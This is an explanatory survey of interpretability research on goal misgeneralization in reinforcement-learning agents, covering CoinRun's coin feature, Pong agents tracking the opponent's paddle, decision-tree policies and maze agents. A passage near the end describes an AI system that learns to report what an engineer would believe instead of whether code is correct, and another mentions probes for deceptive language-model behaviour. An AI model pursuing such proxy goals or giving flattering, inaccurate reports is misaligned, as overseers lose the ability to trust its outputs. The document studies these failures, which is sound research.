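The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants, all learned in training. The function σ commonly sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z records how active that feature is. A standard version of the training minimizes

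|x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so the autoencoder pays for errors in the copy and also for activity in the code, with λ setting the balance.

To see why this separates mixed features, suppose a layer has two channels and represents a coin as (1, 0), a saw as (0, 1) and an enemy as (0.7, 0.7). Someone reading the channels would mistake an enemy for a weak coin and a weak saw. An autoencoder with only coin and saw features could reproduce the enemy's activations with two entries of 0.7, for a sparsity penalty of 1.4λ. Adding a third feature along (0.7, 0.7) reduces this to a single entry of 1 and a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours giving the enemy its own feature.

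The basic training objective does not depend on whether a feature affects the agent's behaviour, which attributions are meant to measure. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a game-playing agent and added a term that trained the autoencoder to also predict, from z, the agent's scores for its possible actions. This encouraged the autoencoder to keep information relevant to the agent's choices.

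In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent, a six-layer transformer, puts shapes into four buckets and is told only whether each move was accepted. One of two rules applies, and every shape belongs in a different bucket under each. Circles, for example, go in bucket 0 under the first rule and bucket 1 under the second. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, the agent follows a sensible strategy: it tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the move is rejected.

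For each shape and bucket, they selected the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. In every decision that used a bucket, at least one of the features selected for that bucket was active. The same was true of shapes in 78.5% of the decisions that used them. But when at least one feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because the features tended to be right about the same decisions but wrong about different ones.

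Some single features were easier to interpret. One was active mainly at the start of an episode when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess at the rule. An investigator studying CoinRun would need to find something more like this feature than a coin detector, because it tracks what the agent does in a certain situation and not just what is on the board. However, Tan and colleagues knew the two rules in advance and chose their concepts based on them. They also did not remove features to see whether the agent's play changed, so their work has no counterpart to the saw experiment.

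Giving an autoencoder more features does not always make it more informative. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on 24 agents that played Ms. Pacman, and found that roughly 70–85% of the features never activated in a large sample of games. Judging an autoencoder's quality is also hard, since nobody knows a network's true features. Chanin audited six standard measures of autoencoder quality used on language models and concluded that two were so unreliable that researchers should stop using them. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained.

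No published study appears to have applied a sparse autoencoder to a CoinRun agent. The closest work is *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. It studies an agent that plays Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues adapted to make their keys and chests levels. The agent collects blue, green and red keys in that order and then a gem. Its five-layer convolutional design follows that of Hilton and colleagues. Autoencoders trained on the last two convolutional layers reconstructed the activations almost perfectly but did not produce a separate feature for each key. Like the original channels, individual features responded to several targets, with a different activation level for each.

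The overall level of activation seems to help determine the target. In a maze without locks, the agent normally went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key in 94%. Such a large shift takes the network outside its normal range, so it may not reflect how the network ordinarily chooses. Even so, an investigator who expected one feature per target would have missed the pattern. It is still unknown whether an autoencoder trained on the CoinRun agent would separate the coin from the speed square, or find any feature for moving right.

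## Why the agent's coin feature did not reveal that it ignores the coin

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, Jack Koch (username jbkjr) and Langosco (2021) took the network that Hilton and colleagues had published in 2020 and ran it on levels with the coin moved. Unless the agent happened to bump into the coin, it ran past it to the right-hand end, just like the agents that their own group had trained. Yet one feature in the network clearly responded to coins and usually had positive attribution for the critic's estimate, so a reader could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin.

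Researchers found the features before they found the failure, so this case is a fair historical test of whether examining the agent's internals could have revealed the proxy goal. Several things could explain why the coin feature did not reveal it.

### The reanalysis of the published network

The agent's behaviour did not show which part of the network was ignoring the coin. The critic might still assign value to the coin while the actor steered the agent past it, or both might ignore it. To find out, jbkjr and Langosco applied the original tools to the agent's play in the shifted levels.

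They began with attribution for the critic's estimate. In the shifted levels, the coin generally no longer had any positive attribution.

Next, jbkjr and Langosco repeated the factorization that had produced the readable features, this time using images from the shifted levels. Several features, rather than one, now had many coins among their strongest examples, some together with saws and others with coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. They call these results "somewhat inconclusive". The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they could not tell how.

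Finally, they tracked the critic's estimate through a full episode in a shifted level. It may have risen a little in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall. They considered this the clearest of the three results, though it comes from a single episode. A commenter, adamShimi, asked whether they had tried more episodes, and the thread contains no answer.

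They concluded that the actor and critic had both come to favour the proxy over the coin. But all three analyses concern the critic, so their only evidence about the actor is that it ran past the coin.

### Hilton's objections

Jacob Hilton replied in the comments under the post that he had "no doubt" the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he raised four problems with the analysis of its network, each of which suggests a further experiment.

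The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which has two speed squares. The shifted levels came from the Procgen version, which has none, so the coin's position was not the only change. The missing squares might affect the coin feature, because it also responds to one of them. A simple control would be to run the network on Procgen levels with the coin in its usual place. If the coin's attribution disappeared there too, moving the coin would not be the cause. Hilton also pointed out that his team had published a network trained on the Procgen version, which would avoid the mismatch.

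The mismatch matters less for the finding about behaviour, because the agent still played competently without the squares and agents trained on the Procgen version also ran past the coin.

Hilton's next objection was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the shifted levels both to choose the feature directions and to measure attribution. The factorization keeps only the directions that account for most of the attribution. If the coin direction still had some attribution in shifted levels, but less than in ordinary ones, the factorization could omit it, making it seem to have vanished. Choosing the directions in ordinary levels and then measuring them in shifted ones avoids this problem.

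Even a real fall in attribution could have two causes, because attribution is activation multiplied by average gradient, and either could have dropped. Suppose the coin feature has an activation of 2 and an average gradient of 0.01, so its attribution is 0.02. The attribution falls to 0.005 if the activation drops to 0.5, which would mean the early layers detect the moved coin poorly. It also falls to 0.005 if the gradient drops to 0.0025, which would mean the early layers detect the coin as well as before but the later layers respond to it less. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

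Recording the two numbers separately would show how much each contributes. A researcher could also copy the coin feature's activation from an ordinary level into a shifted one. If the critic's estimate then rose as it does in ordinary levels, the later layers would still be responding to the feature, and the weakness would be in detecting the coin.

The feature quite possibly detects coins poorly when they are away from the wall. Given the sizes of the network's filters, each position in layer 2b takes its input from a patch of the image 24 pixels wide, more than a third of the screen's width. In training, that patch would often have included both the coin and part of the wall, so the apparent coin feature may partly detect coins next to walls.

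Hilton's last objection was that a feature's strongest example images can make a minor influence look major. If a feature responds mainly to coloured ground and only slightly to coins, its strongest examples may contain coins because the coin adds a little more activation. Finding coins in the examples for several features therefore doesn't show that the coin detector has split into several features. A better test would erase the coin from images across the feature's whole activation range and measure how far the activation falls.

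No one appears to have published any of these experiments on this network. Neel Nanda's list of open problems in interpretability, *200 COP in MI*, includes using Hilton's techniques to predict the CoinRun agent's misgeneralization. The nearest attempt may be *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about another CoinRun agent. It reports that swapping the agent's internal direction for saws with its direction for boxes, which are safe to land on, led the agent to jump onto saws much more often. The draft gives no figures and describes no similar test for the coin.

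### Measuring the critic directly

Another way to avoid most of these problems is to ignore the features and measure the critic's output. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported only how the agents behaved. The 2022 revision, retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this measurement.

Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without, the critic's average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

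Koch and colleagues also computed the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change in the image would affect the estimate most. They looked only at the gradient's size because its sign was often hard to interpret. For example, saws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. The resulting maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin in both training and shifted levels, though they warn that the coin might still matter somewhat.

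The comparison of averages is the stronger evidence, because it requires no labels and no choice of layer or feature. It also avoids the mismatch between versions, since its agents trained on Procgen levels. But these were the group's own agents, with a larger network and a tenth of the training that Hilton's agent had, so their critics may have learned something different. An average over 950 images could also miss a small effect, and the coin's effect on a critic is probably small.

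If an agent almost always succeeds and is n steps from the coin, an accurate estimate of its discounted reward is about 0.999ⁿ of the full reward. That is 0.82 at 200 steps, 0.95 at 50 and 0.99 at 10. The critic's estimate should therefore rise when the end of the level comes into view, because the coin and the wall both indicate that few steps remain. This means the sight of the coin can raise the estimate even if the agent is not trying to reach it.

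We should expect positive attribution for the coin even if the agent isn't trying to get it. The size of the attribution means little either, because ordinary levels don't determine how the critic divides the credit. Hilton and colleagues gave an example. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of the level, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, the critic would be equally accurate in training.

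### Detecting the coin and pursuing it

A network detects coins if some of its activations reliably change when a coin is present. It pursues coins if those activations also steer it to them. Researchers have found that other networks can detect something without this affecting their output.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the activations that represented the objects, but replacing these with activations from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count, so an investigator relying on probes to find the layer that affects the answer would have picked the wrong one.

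*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. The researchers started with probes that could detect whether the model was being truthful or deceptive. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then altered groups of features and watched how its behaviour changed. Many of the features that the probes relied on seemed to reflect the model's behaviour rather than cause it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Lee Sharkey, who had run the gradient maps for the moved-coin paper, Chughtai and colleagues also warn that being able to decode a concept from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

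Choosing the layer with the clearest object detectors may make the mistake more likely. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied the key-collecting Heist agent, whose network follows Hilton's design. Probes identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy in the fourth convolutional layer but 76.8% in the second dense layer, while accuracy for the direction of its next move rose from 63.6% to 67.3%. If the CoinRun network is similar, layer 2b shows mostly what the agent has recognized and much less about what it will do. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's second-to-last layer does not represent the coin at all.

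Three explanations could account for the coin feature in Hilton's network, and deleting the feature would help to separate them.

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the feature, coin at the end wall | Effect of deleting the feature, coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects the coin, but neither output depends on it | None | None |
| The critic uses the feature and the actor does not | Estimate changes, moves stay the same | Estimate changes, moves stay the same |
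| The feature has an effect only beside a wall | Estimate changes, moves may change | None |

Hilton's network briefly misidentified a background shape as a coin, and the critic's estimate jumped in response, which is some evidence against the first explanation. In the 950-image comparison, however, a visible coin made no discernible difference even at the end of the level, so the first explanation may be right for the agents that Koch and colleagues trained.

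The critic could easily use the coin while the actor ignored it. In Hilton's network, the two share every layer up to a set of 512 numbers. The critic's estimate is one weighted sum of those numbers, and the score for each action is another, so the critic can use information about the coin that the actor's weights cancel out. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that when the actor and critic had separate networks in Procgen games, the actor's representations carried more information about which action the agent had taken, and the critic's carried more about how one moment led to the next. The study did not look for coins, so it shows only that such a split is plausible.

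The third explanation fits the reanalysis best. Suppose the critic computes

F(c, w) = 0.95 + 0.02cw

where c is 1 if the network detects a coin and w is 1 if it detects a wall beside it. At the end of an ordinary level both are 1, and integrated gradients splits their joint effect of 0.02 equally, giving the coin an attribution of 0.01. When the coin is away from the wall, w is 0 and the coin's attribution is 0, although the network detects it just as well. This would explain why the attribution disappeared, but so might the missing speed squares. It also says nothing about the actor, which could ignore the coin even beside a wall.

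*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports a test of this kind on an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. The researchers measured how the agent's activations differed with and without the cheese, then subtracted that difference while it played. The agent then ignored the cheese most of the time, so the information it had detected about the cheese had been affecting its moves. No one appears to have published an equivalent test for the coin.

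### What an analyst could have inferred in 2020

An analyst using the published interface could have concluded that the network detected something that was usually a coin, and that detecting it tended to raise the critic's estimate in ordinary levels. But coins always appear near long walls, and the coin feature also responds to running right at full speed. Both facts had been published, and both were reasons for caution. An analyst who took them seriously might have thought to move the coin.

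The interface could not show that the agent was pursuing the coin. Saws appear throughout the level and kill an agent that doesn't steer around them, so the actor has to learn to use what the network detects about them. But it can ignore the coin feature during training, because running right gets the agent to the coin anyway. The saw experiment may have made it tempting to assume that the coin feature affected the agent's moves too, because deleting the saw feature made the agent run into saws.

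Hilton and colleagues deleted the feature that detects saws and counted how many ordinary levels the agent still solved. The same test on the coin feature would not have shown whether the agent pursues the coin. The coin is often off screen, so even an agent that pursues coins has to learn to run right without seeing one. If that agent stopped detecting coins, it would probably keep running right and hit the coin by accident.

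An analyst could have run a more sensitive test by erasing the coin from ordinary images and comparing the actor's scores for each action before and after. If the scores had hardly changed, that would have been good evidence that the coin wasn't guiding the agent, even if nobody had thought of moving the coin. Erasing the coin from the image is a better test than deleting the feature, because the network may have other ways to detect coins, as it did for saws. A large change would have been harder to interpret, since the agent had never seen the end of a level without a coin and might have been reacting to the unfamiliar image.

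Even a clear result would have shown only that the agent was not pursuing the coin. Finding out what it was pursuing would have required tracing what in the network made the actor prefer to move right.

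## Agents whose proxy was found by reading the policy

Nobody has traced what makes the CoinRun actor tend to move right, but in a few simpler games, researchers have inspected an agent and produced a description of its proxy. How much credit to give the inspection depends on what they knew beforehand and whether they then changed the game to check the description.

### A saliency map without the ball

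In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each side scores by getting the ball past the other. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and a simple program moves the left-hand one. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained an agent that beat the program more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the program couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

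They then made saliency maps, which show how much each part of the image affects the agent's output. The method blurs one small spot at a time and measures the change:

I′ = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ A

S = ½ |u(I) − u(I′)|²

Here I is the current image and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask of weights that are highest at the chosen spot and fade to zero around it, so I′ is the current image with only that spot blurred. u is the actor's set of scores for its possible actions, and S is large if blurring the spot changes those scores a lot.

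As the ball approached, the map showed a strong response to the agent's own paddle and almost none to anything else, including the ball. Once the agent had hit its winning shot, the response centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism. The same moves always led to the same result, so it could play a precise sequence without watching the ball closely. They took this as evidence that it had overfitted to one opponent.

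Another explanation of the map is that the agent had followed the ball in earlier images and already worked out where it was going. This is possible because the network has a memory and the method blurs only the current image. Testing the agent against an opponent that moved differently would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Greydanus and colleagues reported no such test. Their map also gave no sign that the opponent's paddle mattered.

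### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that it did. They built agents with a concept bottleneck, meaning that every decision has to pass through a list of quantities that people have named. The agent gets from the image to a move in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
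2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these numbers alone. It starts as a small neural network trained with PPO, and the researchers then fit a decision tree to imitate it.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for example, one tree steered right because the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

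In the Pong position that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. The researchers sampled both heights every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996, where 1 would be perfect. (Two measures based on rank gave 0.995 and 0.964.) An agent that keeps level with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball. The paddle may even be easier to follow than the ball, because the ball flickers.

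To test this, they ran the agents in a version of Pong where the opponent still played but was invisible. The scores below are the agent's points minus the opponent's, so the best possible score is 21.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 16.4 | About the same as random play |
| Concept-bottleneck agent | 17.2 | About the same as random play |
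| Concept-bottleneck agent trained without the opponent's paddle in its list | 17.5 | Still able to play |
| Human | 14.6 | Not tested |
| Random play | −20.7 | Not tested |

The top row matters most because it shows that the weakness was not specific to the bottleneck. The ordinary network had no list of concepts and no tree, yet it failed in the same way. Agents trained with a different algorithm, DQN, had similar drops.

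Importance maps of the ordinary networks had marked the ball and both paddles as important, but such maps show where the relevant pixels are, not how the agent uses them. They could not show that the agent was using one paddle as a substitute for the ball, and most readers would take them to mean that it was following the ball. The maps may still have been accurate, since all three objects could affect the agent's scores, even though it can't play without seeing the opponent.

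When the opponent is hidden, a network might fail only because the image is unfamiliar. The agent trained without the opponent's paddle shows that the altered game is playable, but not why the other agents failed. Delfosse and colleagues also made a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This is a better distinguishing level because everything stays visible and only the link between the paddle's movement and the ball's is broken.

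In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) used that version for a more precise test. They fitted a small decision tree to the choices of a neural network agent and printed it as a Python program. The Pong program scores 15.5 and has six tests. Five concern the ball or its position relative to the agent's paddle. The sixth applies when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half, and it determines whether the agent's paddle moves up or down based on the height of the opponent's paddle.

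The researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that one test. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and its score no longer dropped when the opponent stood still. Since they retrained nothing and changed only one dependence, this is strong evidence that the dependence caused the program's failure, but weaker evidence about the network the program imitates.

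Kohler and colleagues also ranked the quantities that their small programs relied on. For Pong, they highlight the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. This is what a designer would hope to see, so the ranking would have been reassuring even though a single line of the program contained the problem.

By then they knew about the proxy from the earlier study. Delfosse and colleagues, by contrast, knew about the CoinRun result and wanted to find similar failures, but they describe the reliance on the opponent's paddle as previously unknown. They report that they first suspected it from the tree, explained it by looking at the opponent's movements, and confirmed it by altering the game. Of the cases here, this is the best example of researchers finding a proxy in an agent's internals before a changed environment revealed it.

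### A tree with no rule for reaching the goal

A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network may do so poorly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports that on a pendulum swing-up task, where a perfect score is zero, one network scored −169 and a five-level tree fitted to it scored −1,251. Anyone reading that tree would be studying a different policy. The paper's method, SYMPOL, avoids this problem by training the tree itself as the actor, with an ordinary neural network as the critic.

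Trees are hard to train in this way because the result of a yes-or-no test jumps between 0 and 1, which leaves no useful gradient. SYMPOL computes each test as

round(1 / (1 + e^−(x − t)))

where x is the quantity tested and t is a threshold. The agent acts on the rounded result, so every test has a definite answer. When the training program computes gradients, it ignores the rounding and uses the smooth curve underneath.

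Marton and colleagues tried the method on DistShift, a small grid with walls, lava and a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent saw only a three-by-three block of cells and could turn left, turn right or move forward. Each test in its tree checked whether a particular kind of object was in a particular cell.

The trained agent solved the level consistently. According to the researchers' summary of the tree, the agent had learned to keep an empty cell on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had no rule for reaching the goal or for getting around lava that blocked its way.

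They then put the goal and the lava in random places. In one run, the agent followed the wall and got stuck at the lava. In another, it passed the goal in the cell on its left and got stuck at the lava again. The second run is more informative, because getting stuck could be a simple capability failure, but an agent pursuing the goal would have turned into it. Neural network agents behaved the same way, although this had not been apparent from their weights.

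After the agent was retrained with the goal and lava in random places, its new tree checked for the goal first. If the goal was in the cell on the left, the agent turned left, and if it was on the right, the agent turned right. Otherwise the tree checked for walls and other objects ahead, and turned the agent right if lava was directly in front. The agent reached the goal in the example runs that Marton and colleagues show on randomized levels, but they don't give a success rate. Its rules also show that it is still limited, because it reacts to the goal only when the goal is close enough to see.

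This was an easier test of inspection than Pong. DistShift was built to test for misgeneralization, and anyone who knows that the goal never moves will suspect that the agent has learned a fixed route. The training also does not meet Langosco and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization, because a single layout is not varied enough to teach robust skills.

Even so, a reader can check whether the agent pursues the goal by looking for tests in the tree that mention it, without having to guess what the agent pursues instead. If there are none, the agent cannot seek the goal in any level, whereas a saliency map covers only the images that someone has chosen to analyse. The goal can still affect the agent indirectly. A cell that contains the goal is not empty, so the DistShift agent could respond to the goal as it would to any other object in the way.

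### The maze agent and its corner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) report that a maze agent had a bias towards the top right corner. The agent was one of the cheese-seeking mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained, so Trim and Grayston knew about the bias before they started. They looked for signs of it inside the agent's policy, a network with 15 convolutional layers.

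The researchers first examined the channels in the early layers one at a time. In the first layer, the channels responded to walls, paths and corners. In the next layer they looked at, several channels responded to the area around the mouse, but none picked out the cheese. They suggest that the network may ignore the cheese, having never needed it in training, or that the cheese may become recognizable only in deeper layers.

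Their other results make the first explanation doubtful. When they grouped image positions by their activations across all 64 channels of the first layer, they could pick out the cheese, which no single channel had done. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* had already shown that subtracting the cheese's effect on the activations changed where the mouse went. The lack of a cheese channel in one layer is therefore poor evidence that the agent ignores cheese.

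The network's move probabilities are more convincing. In a maze with no cheese, the probability of moving up was over 80%. This fits a preference for the corner, but also a preference for moving up. Trim and Grayston therefore built a maze in which the agent could go up but had to step left to get closer to the corner, and the probability of going left was 96%. With the cheese in the bottom left, the agent moved right, away from it, with a probability of 69%.

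These results favour "go to the corner" over "move up", but they are behavioural evidence, because the researchers changed the maze and measured the network's output probabilities. Each figure also comes from a single hand-made maze.

The saliency maps add little. When the cheese was in the bottom left, the map showed a strong response around the top right corner and a slight one to the cheese, which fits the bias. For another maze, where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top right edge, the paper describes the response to the cheese as high and, a few sentences later, as minimal.

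Trim and Grayston also tested whether the agent was using the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. When they put the mouse in the corner, the probability of it moving left, towards the cheese, was below 10%. Its most likely move was down, at about 51%, which neither explanation predicts. They did not remove any part of the network to see whether the bias disappeared. Their study supports what Langosco and colleagues had already shown, that this agent heads for the corner, but it doesn't identify what in the network causes this.

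### The price of a readable policy

The faulty dependence was written in the trees' rules, whereas the maps and channels of the ordinary networks were compatible with several policies, and only a changed game could show which one a network had learned. But a readable tree shows only its own policy, so Delfosse and colleagues still needed the altered game to find out that ordinary networks had the same weakness. ("Hindsight and blind tests" describes controlled experiments on whether explanation methods help people find a cue they don't already suspect.)

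Readers also can't distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly written reward by reading the rules alone; they have to compare the policy with the reward. In *Kangaroo*, another Atari game that Delfosse and colleagues studied, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up to her captive joey, but agents tended to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earned more reward.

A concept bottleneck needs someone to supply the concepts. Delfosse and colleagues took their list of objects from the game's memory, so it was almost perfect. When they simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and got positions wrong by a few pixels, neural versions of their agents learned about as well in all but one of nine games. Leaving something off the list is more serious. Kohler and colleagues point out that in *Seaquest*, a submarine game, an agent can't respond to its oxygen level if the list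 doesn't include it.

An incomplete list can also hide a proxy. If Delfosse and colleagues had left the opponent's paddle off the list from the start, their agent could not have learned to follow it. Their agent would have been sound, and they would have had no reason to suspect that ordinary networks, which see the whole screen, were doing something else.

It is also unclear how reliably people would spot a proxy in a policy they find readable. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate how well they could follow four kinds of Pong policy and check each policy's reasons. The practitioners rated the Python programs highest, but the survey did not test whether they could find the reliance on the opponent's paddle.

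Size is the other constraint. With 64 nodes, counting tests and final actions, the programs matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games, but no program of that size matched the network at *Tennis* or at controlling one of the simulated walking robots. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) explains that trees deeper than about ten levels are hard to train with the method behind SYMPOL, because the number of nodes doubles with each level. A full ten-level tree has 1,023 tests. Training can also become unstable, because changing the first test sends situations down different branches and can make the later tests useless.

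Images are particularly poor inputs for a readable decision tree. A CoinRun image consists of 12,288 numbers, and a test on one of them, such as the amount of green in a single pixel, would mean almost nothing to a reader. An investigator could instead train a tree on the positions of the coin, walls and hazards. If none of the tree's tests involved the coin, directly or through a related quantity, the investigator would know without moving the coin that the agent wasn't seeking it. But a network trained on images might have learned something different, and the investigator would still have to test that network to find out.

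## Telling a goal from its proxy before any test separates them

An investigator can read a small decision tree to check whether it mentions the coin, but a convolutional network has no such list of rules. On ordinary levels, an agent that seeks coins behaves the same as one that runs right, so an investigator with only those levels needs to find an internal difference between the two.

Langosco and colleagues point to a known, related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer the reward behind the behaviour it observes. The problem is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well.

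### When two goals tie

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. A distribution is a way of generating situations, such as "random levels with the coin at the end wall". They say Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some other distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.

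From these definitions they prove that training can produce goal misgeneralization even when the reward is correct. Suppose that training might output any agent that is optimal under the training distributions. Consider an agent that pursues Ũ optimally everywhere. Its policies under the training distributions are optimal for Ũ and therefore also for U, so training might output it. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, it still pursues Ũ optimally and does very badly on U.

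The definition of ambiguity is stricter than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a non-distinguishing level, which required only that policies optimal for the proxy also be optimal for the intended goal. CoinRun meets the stricter definition if both goals amount to reaching the right-hand end as soon as possible. The definition of substantial divergence is also strict. A coin halfway along the level may not meet it, because the coin may lie in the path of some policy that is optimal for running right. A coin on a ledge away from every fastest route would meet it.

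Friedl and colleagues mainly study whether developers can train an AI system to answer honestly. In one of their examples, a system labels code as correct or faulty, and a human engineer's judgement determines its reward. The goals "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would think" earn the same reward as long as the engineer is always right. They lead to different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, the second goal earns more reward, even though it is the wrong one.

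The proof shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but not how often. It assumes that, for all the developers know, training could output any of the optimal agents. In practice, CoinRun training strongly favours one kind, since agents trained by different groups have all learned to run right. Results for some maze agents are closer to the proof's assumption. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, then offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. A yellow line is equally bright in the image's red and green channels, so nothing about the line itself favoured either colour.

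The result also does not rule out methods that look inside the network. It covers training strategies that depend only on behaviour, and it represents an agent as a map from distributions to policies, with no weights or activations. Two agents can be different maps and still agree on every training distribution. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to give feedback during training, but leave this to future work.

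The two agents' weights must differ somewhere, but the easiest way to tell the agents apart is to run them on an image with a moved coin, which is the distinguishing test itself. Telling them apart using only ordinary levels is harder. Even a complete record of the activations on those levels could miss the difference, since part of a network might stay inactive on every ordinary image and become active only when the coin has been moved.

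### Several critics with the same estimate

Hilton and colleagues' example of a critic whose estimate should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of a level shows what examining a network's internals could add. Suppose the critic adds one fixed amount when the network detects a coin and another when it detects a long wall. The critic is accurate on ordinary levels if the two amounts sum to 2, and infinitely many pairs of amounts do.

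The table compares two such critics from the original example with two other possible critics. All four raise the estimate by 2 points when the coin and the wall appear together. The attributions are those integrated gradients would assign in an ordinary level.

| Change in the estimate | Attribution to coin and wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + w | 1 and 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3c − w | 3 and −1 | +3 | −1 |
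| 2w | 0 and 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2cw | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second critic's estimate would rise sharply at the sight of a coin in mid-level and fall at the sight of a bare end wall. The third critic's estimate would not depend on the coin, much like those of the critics that Langosco and colleagues measured in their own agents. On ordinary levels, these critics can't be told apart by their output. But if an attribution method faithfully divides the estimate, the attributions on those same levels distinguish both of them from the first critic.

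The last row shows how this can fail. A critic that responds only to a coin and a wall together has the same attributions as one that values each separately, but predicts a different value for a coin alone. Deleting the coin's activation in an ordinary level would tell them apart. The estimate would fall by 1 point in the critic that values each separately and by 2 in the critic that needs both. The deletion gives the later layers a combination that never occurs in training, a wall with no coin, so the investigator doesn't need a shifted level, but does need to suspect that the coin and the wall matter separately.

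The network must also represent the coin and the wall separately. If the chosen layer has a single feature for "coin beside a wall", that feature gets the full 2 points, and they can't be divided between the coin and the wall. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a translation model. In its imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article could be detecting doctors or detecting men, and both labels fit every training sentence. The model is biased if the neuron detects doctors, but not if it detects men. Naming a feature can therefore be ambiguous in the same way as naming a goal.

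A similar calculation for the actor is more directly related to what the agent will do. Suppose the actor's preference for going right over going left is r when no coin is visible, r + k when a coin is visible ahead, and r − k when a coin is visible behind. Coins are often off screen, so training makes r positive. Training hardly constrains k, because an agent with a large enough r already goes right. But the agent turns back for a coin only if k is larger than r.

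We could estimate k with the test suggested earlier, erasing the coin from ordinary images. With r = 4 and k = 0.5, we should expect the agent to keep running when the coin is behind it. With r = 1 and k = 3, it might turn back, but only if the network responds to coins behind the character as it does to coins ahead. This is doubtful, because the coin is never behind the character in ordinary levels.

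### Predicting the rule that 270 transformers learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested directly whether internals can settle a tie. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training strings:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
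- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Half the training strings satisfied both rules, and half, such as `()))`, satisfied neither. The shifted strings, such as `())(`, had equal numbers of each bracket but were badly nested, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which keeps weights small. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training strings. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

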